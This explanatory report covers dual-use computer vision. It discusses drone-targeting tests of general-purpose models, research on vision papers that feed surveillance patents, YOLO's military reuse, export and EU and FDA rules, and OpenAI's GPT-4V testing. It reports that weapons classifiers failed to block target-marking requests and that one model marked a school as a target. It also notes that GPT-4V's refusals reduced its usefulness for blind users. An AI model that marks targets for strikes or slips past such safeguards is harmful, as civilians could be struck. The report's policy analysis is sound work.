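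Anthropic had announced new classifiers against weapons development two months earlier, but none blocked Vals AI's requests. This may be because the classifiers detect requests to design or build weapons, while a request to mark objects in a picture resembles ordinary image analysis. If so, the safeguard covered using a model to write a drone's software but not to analyze its images.

Vals AI traces the change in Anthropic's models to January 2026, when the company revised the document that describes how Claude should behave. It says the old version emphasised peacefulness and the new one does not. The rate at which models marked at least one target in satellite pictures rose from 6% for Opus 4.5 to 92% for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, and may have better vision or follow instructions more readily. A convincing test would compare two versions of one model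 that differed only in their training on that document. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%, so newer models aren't always more willing to mark targets.

### Speed and onboard computers

A model that can mark targets in a still picture may be useless on a flying drone. Albeu reports that current language models are too slow to aim a moving drone. If a model took ten seconds to answer, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have moved 139 metres. The largest models also run in data centres, so a drone would need a data link, which distance or jamming can break. A small detector, such as one from the widely used YOLO family, can run on the drone itself and process many pictures a second, but it has to learn from labelled examples.

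Jaff and Ozerov think the more immediate danger is that someone could use a large model on the ground to label large amounts of video, then use the labels to train a small detector for a drone. The detector would learn the large model's mistakes, so if the labels included ambulances among the targets, the detector would treat them as targets too. It would also be unable to refuse requests, and no developer could ban its user.

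Flight software written by a large model can also run without that model once it is finished. Slow answers and weak data links therefore limit what the model can do during a flight, but not what it can do beforehand. In civilian work, a farming cooperative could likewise have a large model label pictures of a crop disease, use them to train a small detector, and run the detector over its fields even without a mobile signal.

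### Too weak for a task, or wrong about it

When Fable 5 flew a drone at a wall, the failure was obvious to anyone watching, and the drone got no further. Opus 5.5's answer marking a school had the same form as a correct one, so a person or program at the next step could have acted on it. Poor flying protects people until models improve, which in Drone-Bench has taken months. Marking the wrong target offers no such protection, and it can become more common as models grow more willing to answer.

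Evaluators would have to measure accuracy to detect it. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The data are old, but they include the system's accuracy, human accuracy on the same task and the effect of poor conditions. Vals AI's tests do not provide this information for current models.

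Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that assessors should ask whether military AI systems suit the conditions in which people actually use them, and warns that armed forces have adopted language models much faster than anyone can test them. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. The operator can catch a wrongly marked target, but only with better information than the model has and enough time to use it.

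Whether a system is accurate enough also depends on what its users do with the pictures it flags. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 pictures, of which 20 show what its user is looking for. It flags 18 of those 20 and, by mistake, 2% of the rest, or about 200. It classifies 98% of the pictures correctly. A rescue team that checked every flagged place would find 18 of 20 missing people and make about 200 needless checks, while an armed force that struck every flagged place would hit about 200 wrong ones.

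## From published vision research to surveillance and weapons

Vision research served military and surveillance purposes long before general-purpose models could mark targets in a picture. Two groups have tried to measure how common this is, one by tracing research papers to patents and the other by examining the companies that sponsor vision conferences.

### Following papers into patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) studied papers from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential conference in the field. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025. The researchers found patents that cite the papers through an existing database. Manual checks had shown that over 99% of the database's links were correct, but that it had only 78% of the links that exist. The final collection had more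 than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents.

Six researchers then read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts:

| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal information, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
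| Unspecified images or objects | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, matching the figures in Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* version, *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The sample included only papers that a patent had cited, so these figures don't show that 90% of all vision research extracts human data.

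For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues used a word search to count a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of 57 words or phrases. They counted a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. By this measure, among papers cited by patents, 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s were used in surveillance.

The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that increase came from growth in patenting generally. The total number of papers cited in patents grew by a factor of 3.5, so the number cited in surveillance patents would have grown by the same factor even if their share had stayed at 50%.

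Among institutions with at least ten patented papers, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. Some subfields with high shares, such as background subtraction, which separates moving objects from a still scene, have no obvious connection with people.

### Patents, products and people

Companies patent many inventions that they never sell, and a patent can cite a paper as background without using its method, so a citation in a patent doesn't show that anyone used the research or built the system. The text of a patent does show what the inventors had in mind. One patent, for example, proposes automated patrols of the United States' borders with Canada and Mexico. Kalluri and colleagues argue that such statements rule out the defence that surveillance is only an unforeseen misuse by others.

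Another objection is that analysing people is not always surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. A car that brakes for a pedestrian could meet this definition, as could a game that tracks a player's hands. Their word list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "ad", "hand", "office" and "street".

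To check the list of words, the researchers read ten patents containing each one and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. With a sample this small, a word that is misleading in one patent out of five would still have an 11% chance of showing no misleading uses.

Counting a paper after a single match also makes errors more likely for papers cited by many patents. If each patent independently has a 30% chance of containing a listed word for an innocent reason, a paper cited by one patent has a 30% chance of being wrongly counted, and a paper cited by five has an 83% chance.

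Other errors lead to undercounting. The database missed about a fifth of the links, and for some patents the program could search only the abstract. Many documents also refer to people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but its first figure has labels such as "person sitting" in tiny type.

Sorting the documents by purpose would answer the objection about pedestrians and games more directly. Kalluri and colleagues identified categories of use, from personalised advertising to border control, but they give no percentages because the documents discussed use too inconsistently. They report that none of the 200 documents guaranteed that people would keep control of the data about them. The study is good evidence that patented vision research is mostly about people, but much weaker evidence of how often it leads to surveillance.

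### The companies that sponsor vision conferences

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied companies instead of inventions. They listed the sponsors of 36 meetings of the three leading vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. After removing duplicates and sponsors such as universities and publishers, they were left with 469 technology companies and research institutes.

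They searched each sponsor's website for military or surveillance products, then news reports and funding records, and finally six public databases of companies involved in such work. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties alone for another 70 (15%), or 44% in total. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them. Others did, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril.

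Garcia and Katirai define surveillance more narrowly, requiring actual or potential harm, coercion or control, but their unit of measurement is much broader because a company counts if any part of its business has a documented tie. A large company with one defence contract counts as much as a missile manufacturer, even if the contract is unrelated to the research it sponsors. They acknowledge that their data cannot link a sponsorship to a particular weapon. They also did not examine similar companies that sponsor no vision conferences, so the 44% may reflect the technology industry in general.

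CVPR had few sponsors from 2009 to 2011, and more than 78% of them had military ties. That share fell as other companies joined. Sponsors with surveillance ties, by contrast, were rare until about 2014, when face recognition was becoming much more accurate. This makes it more plausible that the rise in surveillance patents reflects a real change, not just word choice.

A 2020 competition shows why it's hard to judge research by its sponsor or its stated purpose. The European Conference on Computer Vision hosted the competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour, and 151 people took part. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, paid for the prizes and labelled the images. Israeli authorities use its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories. Fairer face recognition reduces the risk that police will mistake one person for another, but it also makes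 it easier to track people whom older systems recognised poorly.

The other case is research on finding landmines, which caused 6,279 casualties in 2024, about 90% of them civilians. One project uses drones to watch trained honeybees, which gather where there are traces of explosives, and another uses microwave images to find buried mines. NATO funded both. An army could use the same methods to clear a path for an attack, but farmers need safe fields regardless of who funds the research. Military funding is a reason to look more closely at a project, but it isn't enough to determine whether the project is harmful.

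### YOLO and its author's withdrawal

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a fast object detector that Joseph Redmon and his colleagues presented at CVPR in 2016. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, describe the third version. It divides the image into a grid and predicts three boxes at each position. Each box comes with 85 numbers: four for its place and size, one for the confidence that it contains an object, and 80 for how likely the object is to belong to each category in a standard training set. At an N by N grid, the output therefore contains

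N × N × 3 × (4 + 1 + 80)

numbers. The network makes these predictions at three scales to find both large and small objects. It takes 22 milliseconds to process a small image, or about 45 images a second. A rival detector called SSD was about as accurate but took three times as long.

The 80 category scores are the only part of this design that is specific to particular kinds of object. A developer can train the same network on other labelled pictures to find zebras, tumours or tanks. Its speed is useful both for a car that has to brake in time and for a drone that has to follow a vehicle.

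Redmon was already uneasy about this in 2018, when he ended the YOLOv3 report by asking what people would do with such detectors. He hoped that most would use them for things like counting zebras in a national park, but pointed out that much of the research took place at Google and Facebook and that the military paid for a lot of the rest. In a footnote, he disclosed his own funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research.

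Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing vision research because of military uses and threats to privacy. Accounts differ on whether he saw little benefit in computer vision as a whole or only in face recognition. *Code No Evil* reports him saying that computer vision had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". The summary in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2020) places the remark directly after a sentence about face recognition, which suggests the narrower meaning. That reading fits better with the hope he had expressed for other uses.

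Redmon has since returned to the field. *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026), a talk at a workshop on AI for peace, presents his thinking since he left. After his earlier work on a general-purpose detector, he now works at the research institute Ai2 on models that analyse images of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups.

### YOLO in Russian military software

After he withdrew, others could still use the code he had published. In a 2026 opinion article in Asia Times, Stephen Bryen, a former US defence official, stated that Russia's Svod system uses YOLO to identify targets in drone video and satellite pictures. Svod is software that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. It combines reconnaissance feeds, maps and unit status, according to NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*. Russia reportedly finished testing it in December 2025 and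 planned to deploy it first in April 2026, according to United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*.

Bryen gives no source for the claim that Svod uses YOLO, and it remains unconfirmed. The best evidence comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute that studied Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* confirms that Russian developers adapt YOLO for military use, along with the language models Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, but it discusses Svod separately. Bryen names the same four models, so he may have attributed to Svod what is established only for Russian military software in general.

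It is unclear how much YOLO helped Russia's armed forces. They consider their computer vision relatively mature, rating it 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, compared with 1 to 3 for software that processes language. They have been collecting drone video since 2025 to train models, and a Russian research centre gives defence companies free software for building their own detectors. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also reports that more than half of the AI-related electronic parts recovered from Russian drones came from American companies, despite sanctions.

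A general detector is only one of several things these developers need. If Redmon had never published YOLO, they could have started from SSD or another competing design and probably accepted a slower detector for a time. A single paper may add little to an army's capabilities even when the army uses its method, because researchers have published many substitutes. This also limits what one researcher can achieve by leaving the field.

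### The NeurIPS checklist and the "direct path" test

Redmon announced his decision during a discussion of a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For the 2020 meeting, the organisers asked authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work. They later replaced this with a checklist that covers whether a paper discusses its possible benefits and harms. In the instructions, the organisers acknowledge that many papers are basic research with no particular application, but ask authors to point out a harmful use if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, someone who improves an image generator should mention fake pictures, but someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks in general need not.

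The test works well for research on a specific task. A stalker could use PIGEON with little further work, for example, and its makers withheld the weights because of the risk of misuse. The path to misuse is longer for a paper on a better general detector or vision encoder. The researchers can truthfully answer that there is no direct path, since someone else has to choose the objects, collect the pictures and build the product.

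The length of the path from research to a harmful use is a poor measure of total harm. Suppose developers use a general detector in 1,000 products, 20 of which track people without their consent, and a specialised tracking method in five products, all of which do so. The detector contributes to four times as many harmful products, but only the specialised method has a direct path. The detector may still deserve publication because of the other 980 products, but the checklist gives researchers who publish it no reason to consider the 20.

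Vision papers can fall outside the test for other reasons. An author who calls people "objects" can make a method for tracking them look generic. Redmon and Farhadi released YOLOv3 as a technical report, and a conference checklist covers only submitted papers. Reviewers also have to decide within months, but Kalluri and colleagues estimate that a patent typically follows a paper by three to four years.

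There is still a good case for the exemption. Researchers working on background subtraction in the 1990s could not have listed the products that would later depend on it. In 2018 Redmon foresaw military use, but only in general terms, and a reviewer could have done little with that warning. Rejecting the report would have left the earlier versions of YOLO and its competitors available.

Warnings also lose their value if nearly every paper carries one. Kalluri and colleagues used a word search to identify surveillance patents, and found that these cited about four in five of the 2010s papers that had been cited by any patent. If all of those papers had included the sentence "this method could be used for surveillance", the warning would not have helped readers distinguish a face tracker from a method for sharpening edges. Authors would soon copy the sentence from one paper to the next.

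Restricting a release does more than a warning, but it suits specific systems such as PIGEON better than components with many good uses. Withholding such a component would also keep it from doctors, ecologists and mine-clearing teams. A licence that forbids military use avoids this problem and may influence a company that has lawyers and could lose customers, but it is unlikely to stop an army at war that already gets its electronics despite sanctions.

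On a more useful checklist, authors would report facts they already know instead of making predictions. These would include whether they trained or tested a method on pictures of people, whether it runs on hardware small enough for a drone, who paid for the work, and how they have limited its release. The YOLOv3 report contains most of this information, spread over its tables, a footnote and a joke about the military. A later assessor could have learned from it that the detector was fast, freely available and easy to adapt, but could not have predicted a Russian targeting program.

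## Laws that classify vision systems by intended purpose

Like conference organisers, legislators have to write rules before anyone knows how people will use a method. Many laws therefore attach duties to the purpose for which a company designs or sells a system, but they differ in how they establish that purpose. An American export rule from 2020 relied on a technical description of the software. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on what the provider writes about its system, while American medical device law lets the regulator consider evidence beyond the company's own statements.

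### An export rule for satellite-image software

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce's export control agency, began requiring a licence to export one kind of image-analysis software to any country except Canada. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, describes this as the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

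The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave the software the classification 0D521. It covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition network, to analyse such images automatically. The software also had to do all four of the following:

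1. let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, and so collect examples of the object and of other things
2. adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on both sets of examples
4. use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its "rotational pattern"

These criteria describe a tool, regardless of what its user is looking for. The exporter would need a licence whether an intelligence analyst used the tool to find tanks or a tax office used it to find swimming pools. Officials considered military use earlier, when they decided what to list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), which created this type of listing, bases that decision on military or intelligence advantage or on foreign policy. Companies can't use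 the normal appeals process to challenge the decision.

The rule covered only software and, according to Akin Gump, left out commodities, services and the technology needed to develop or use the software. A company could presumably have analysed a foreign customer's pictures and sent back the results without a licence. But a company in the United States needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, even if that employee had written it.

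Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advised that the rule probably did not cover software lacking any one of the four features, but probably did cover separate programs that together had all four. A developer might therefore have avoided the rule by training the network on objects at many angles instead of rotating every example to the same orientation. Akin Gump pointed out that the rule's scope was also unclear because BIS had not defined "geospatial", which might mean only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft or might include a phone video with GPS data. The Internet Association (2020), an industry group, objected that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security.

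### How the rule lapsed

A listing of this type lasts one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed the same control to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports. According to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States made its proposal within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for it in their limited discussions in 2021. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022.

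The second extension ended on 6 January 2023. Under eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of the relevant regulation, a listing expires unless BIS extends it or moves the item to another classification. BIS must publish any extension. An item whose listing expires becomes "EAR99", so it is still subject to export law but is not on any control list. Exporters can usually send such items abroad without a licence, except to sanctioned countries and restricted users.

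The control on the imagery software has very probably lapsed, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists it under 0D521. The entry gives the 2023 date, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy from June 2026, shows no amendment since January 2022. The same table still contains an epoxy whose listing had an end date in 2016.

### Would a general-purpose model have met the criteria?

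A vision-language model that reads satellite images would almost certainly not have met the rule's criteria. The rule covered software for training a network, and the model is the result of training. Many vision encoders are also transformers rather than convolutional networks. A chat window does not collect positive and negative examples of an object, and answering a question about a picture does not involve rotating objects to a common orientation. Opus 5.5's readiness to mark targets in satellite images would not have changed its classification.

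The answer is less clear if someone uses the model to label training pictures for a small detector, as Jaff and Ozerov of Vals AI fear. If a company added an interface for choosing objects, a program that aligned the examples, and a convolutional detector, the combination might have met all four criteria. On Wilson Sonsini's reading, the parts that together met the criteria would have needed a licence. But the rule was about tools for a person who marks the examples by hand, and here the general-purpose model would have marked them instead.

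Technical criteria work better when officials can measure the worrying property. The same regulation controls certain thermal cameras partly by whether they record more than 60 frames a second and whether their sensors have more than 111,000 elements. Nobody has found a comparable number for a model's ability to recognise vehicles from above.

A later American control classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them instead. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open-weight models are exempt, as are closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The open-weight exemption would cover Kimi K3, however well it identified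 where photographs were taken or flew simulated drones. In May 2025 the department announced that it planned to withdraw the rule, which, as Pillsbury puts it, left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The weights control was still in the regulations in June 2026, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports a plan to rescind the rule formally by the end of that September.

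### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some practices and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked with this year's changes, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. Since advertising counts, a company can't avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding a use in its instructions while promoting it on its website.

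The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider must consider such misuse in its risk management only if the system is already classified as high-risk, and that classification depends largely on the intended purpose. For example, software sold for sorting holiday photographs doesn't become high-risk just because the company selling it can easily foresee that an employer will use it to screen job applicants.

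### Biometric categories and emotions

The bans in Article 5 apply to the use of a system as well as its sale. One forbids systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Another forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who gave staff photographs to a general-purpose chatbot and asked which of them looked angry could break this ban, even though the chatbot's developer never intended that use.

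*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, explains that where the Act permits emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, the organisation using it must inform the people concerned. This requirement doesn't help when the organisation conceals the use, since the person in the picture has no other way to find out.

The ban does not list sex among its traits, so it does not cover a model that infers sex from retinal photographs. But the high-risk list includes biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, and sex is a protected characteristic in EU law. A product sold to sort people by sex from retinal photographs would therefore probably be high-risk.

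The ban lists race, so it might apply to the models that Banerjee and colleagues studied if medical scans count as biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing and relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which could include an X-ray. But an introductory passage in the Act links the term to its meaning in data protection law, where the data must also allow someone to identify the person. It is unclear whether an ordinary medical scan meets this requirement, though Banerjee and colleagues did examine a model trained to recognise individual patients from chest X-rays.

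If scans count as biometric data, a system designed to infer patients' race from them could be illegal. A diagnostic model that merely retains information about race would still be lawful, because a "biometric categorisation system" is one whose purpose is to assign people to categories. A hospital that predicted race to check its diagnostic model for bias would have to rely on the exception for labelling datasets, which might not cover this use.

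### The high-risk list and its new dates

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, among them certain kinds of biometrics, recruitment, policing, border control, and setting prices for life and health insurance. A tool that estimates smoking from eye scans would fall under the insurance use if an insurer used it to set premiums. Annex I lists product laws, including the law on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

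These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delays them, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the uses in Annex III, which moves their date to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for the products in Annex I, which moves theirs to 2 August 2028. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was for systems already on the market, so a police force buying a new system in 2028 probably can't count on the extra time.

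The bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus adds two more from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans cover AI-generated sexual images, not the analysis of real pictures.

### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company whose employee uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs, although Microsoft forbids it. One lawyer in the article calls this a "massive time bomb", since the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

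This rule is the Act's most direct response to unplanned uses, since it places responsibility on the company that chose the new use. But that company has the least information about the system. It did not choose the training data and may be able to test for only a few of the model's weaknesses. The original provider must normally help it with information and technical access, unless the provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have good reason to forbid sensitive uses in writing, even if they expect them to happen.

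Unlike the company, a stalker who asks a chatbot where an acquaintance took a photograph has no deployer's duties under the Act. The Act defines a "deployer" as an organisation or person who uses an AI system, but excludes personal, non-professional use. Only other laws, such as those on harassment, restrain the stalker.

### Military use, research and general-purpose models

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a drone system that marks vehicles for a rescue service, but not one that does so only for an army. According to an introductory passage in the Act, a system sold for both kinds of purpose remains covered. This exclusion refers only to AI systems, whereas the one for scientific research also refers to models. A general-purpose model also offered to the public would therefore still be subject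 to the Act, even if one of the developer's customers for it is an army.

The research exclusion covers systems and models developed and used solely for research. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, except testing in real-world conditions. A university could therefore train a model to infer race from X-rays in order to study the problem, as Banerjee and colleagues did, and publish the result.

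The EU added separate duties for general-purpose models late in the drafting, after generative AI spread quickly. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of a model's intended purpose. All developers of such models have transparency duties, which are lighter for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add others.

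These duties apply to the large models that can locate photographs and mark vehicles, but it is less clear what the developer must do about either ability. A systemic risk has to affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale, so mass tracking of protesters might qualify, but one stalker's use of a model would not. Small specialised models also fall below the threshold. Adapting RETFound to a new task took 1.2 hours of fine-tuning. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 23 million of the threshold.

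### Intended use in American device law

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Software or another article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to treat or prevent disease. A model that estimates heart attack risk from a retinal photograph is a device if a company sells it for that purpose. The same model sold only to infer sex would probably not be a device, because sex is not a disease or a condition to diagnose.

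The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to accept a company's description of what its product is for. Under its regulations, the FDA can infer the company's "objective intent" from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A label that says "not for medical use" would therefore give little protection to a company whose program accepts only X-rays and returns diagnoses.

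Software that advises doctors can be exempt from FDA regulation if the doctor can check the basis for its advice, but this exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images. Image-reading programs therefore normally need FDA review, which is for a particular use. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs of adults with diabetes. The company would need a new review to sell it for predicting heart attacks as well, even if the underlying network stayed the same.

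Doctors have more freedom than companies because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor may therefore use an authorised device for a purpose outside its label. Under its regulations, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely because the maker knows that doctors use the device that way.

General-purpose chatbots, which some radiologists already use on difficult cases, fit this scheme poorly. The protection for makers applies to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from review, and a chatbot is normally neither. The agency could in principle treat widespread medical use that the developer knows about as evidence of intent. The developer could answer that it sells the chatbot for writing, programming and many other tasks, and that use by a few radiologists doesn't change its purpose. Both positions are reasonable, and the wording of the regulation doesn't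 settle which is right.

### Four examples

The table applies the three laws to uses from earlier sections. It treats 0D521 as if it were still in force.

| Use | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal model that infers sex | AI Act: probably high-risk if sold to sort people by sex. Device law: if also sold to diagnose disease | 0D521; the AI Act's ban; device law if it only infers sex | Whether a retinal photograph counts as biometric data |
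| Chatbot that locates a photo | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 0D521; device law; the high-risk list in ordinary use | Police use to check whether evidence is genuine |
| Robot that reads manuals | AI Act: if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment | 0D521; the high-risk list and device law for ordinary kitchen use | Device law, if sold to disabled patients for a medical purpose |
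| General model that marks vehicles in drone images | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 0D521; device law; the AI Act's rules on systems if use is exclusively military | How to treat a system that serves both an army and a rescue service |

None of the four examples would have needed a licence under 0D521, although the last does much of what the rule seems intended to control. The second and fourth fall under the AI Act mainly because of the computing power used to train the model, since neither working out where a photograph was taken nor marking a vehicle is on the high-risk list.

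### Arguments about rules based on purpose

Rules based on purpose keep burdens in proportion to the risk of each use. A rule about a vision encoder would have to treat a screen reader for blind people the same as a camera that logs number plates if both were built on it. Rules based on purpose also cover small models that a computing threshold would miss. In the EU, a retinal model sold to price health insurance would be high-risk however little computing power it took to train.

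Companies also gain legal certainty, because a provider can learn most of its duties from its product documents before it sells anything. Otherwise it would have to predict every use that customers might find, which even CLIP's developers could not do. Researchers benefit too. If every model that could reveal a patient's race needed approval before anyone could study it, researchers might have learned much later that X-rays reveal race, or the first person to discover it might not have wanted to publish it.

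The main objection to these laws is that a model's use can change while the model stays the same. Recalling or inspecting the software would reveal no difference, because the new use depends only on the user's prompt and image. Vals AI asked ordinary models to mark military vehicles, and the models served as targeting tools for that one answer. Google replied that it had not designed or intended its models for this use, which is close to the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. The reply is much stronger as a legal defence than as evidence that the models are safe.

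The objection is weaker for specialised products. A company that wants to sell a heart-risk test must advertise it as one, and the advertisement brings the product under the law. People who misuse general-purpose models don't need to advertise. Authorities can still enforce the change-of-purpose rule and the bans against them, but only after learning what they did. An employer's request for a list of angry staff may appear in the developer's logs, but not if the employer runs an open-weight model on its own computer.

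Relying more on technical criteria would not solve this. In 2020, BIS described one way of training a detector, and a different kind of model could soon recognise vehicles from above without being trained that way. A rule based on purpose would have stayed useful for longer, since the purpose of finding military vehicles in satellite images is the same whichever network is used. But it would have given BIS no technical feature to check for in a model whose developer had never mentioned satellites.

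## Assessing a general-purpose model for uses nobody planned

Developers of general-purpose models have to choose most of their own safety tests, because few laws specify which abilities to check before release. OpenAI had to do this in 2023, when it prepared to let people include images in their questions to GPT-4. It described its tests in a system card, a developer's public account of a model's risks and safeguards.

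### What OpenAI tested in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests by the company and outside experts. OpenAI tested whether the model could identify people in photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who represented private individuals. It then trained the model to refuse such requests and reported a refusal rate above 98%. The model also refused to state a person's race or age, or to guess things that a picture can't establish, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

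These refusals made the model less useful to blind users. OpenAI had given early access to Be My Eyes, an organisation whose app describes pictures to people with little or no sight. Its testers repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

The company treated location differently and did not include it on its list of requests about people that the model should refuse. It found that the model could usually identify no more than the city, which made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact position with the model alone.

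The model gave testers with medical training both right and wrong answers to the same question about a scan, and it could confuse the patient's left and right sides. OpenAI declared the model unfit for any medical function. The model could interpret some very specialised scientific diagrams, but it merged neighbouring labels, missed symbols and misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure. OpenAI did little new testing on weapons because it had already assessed GPT-4 in that area and judged that image input made no meaningful difference.

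The limit on location was a lack of skill, and it has since disappeared. By 2026, Anthropic's best model placed nearly a quarter of its test photographs within 1 km of the correct location. The judgement about weapons is also out of date, because a model needs image input to mark a vehicle in a drone's picture. Some radiologists now consult chatbots about difficult scans, though models still make serious errors on them. Better vision did not remove the refusal to name people, because that refusal was a rule.

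### Starting from a threat or from an ability

An assessor can start with a threat model and identify the abilities it requires. For example, a stalker who already knows the target's city needs a model that can find the exact spot within it, so the assessor would test that ability. This approach produces relevant tests, but only for threats the assessor has listed.

Assessors can instead start with a new ability and ask who might use it. If a model can now read tiny print in photographs, its users might include a blind shopper, an archivist and someone recording number plates. This can reveal uses nobody had listed, but it has no clear stopping point because a general ability has too many uses to test.

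OpenAI tested for dangers it already had in mind, but it also, in effect, relied on early users to find new uses. It sampled requests that more than a thousand of them made in July and August 2023. A fifth of the sampled requests were for general descriptions or explanations of an image. When OpenAI looked more closely, it found people asking about diagnoses, treatments and medication, and it used these findings to refine its tests.

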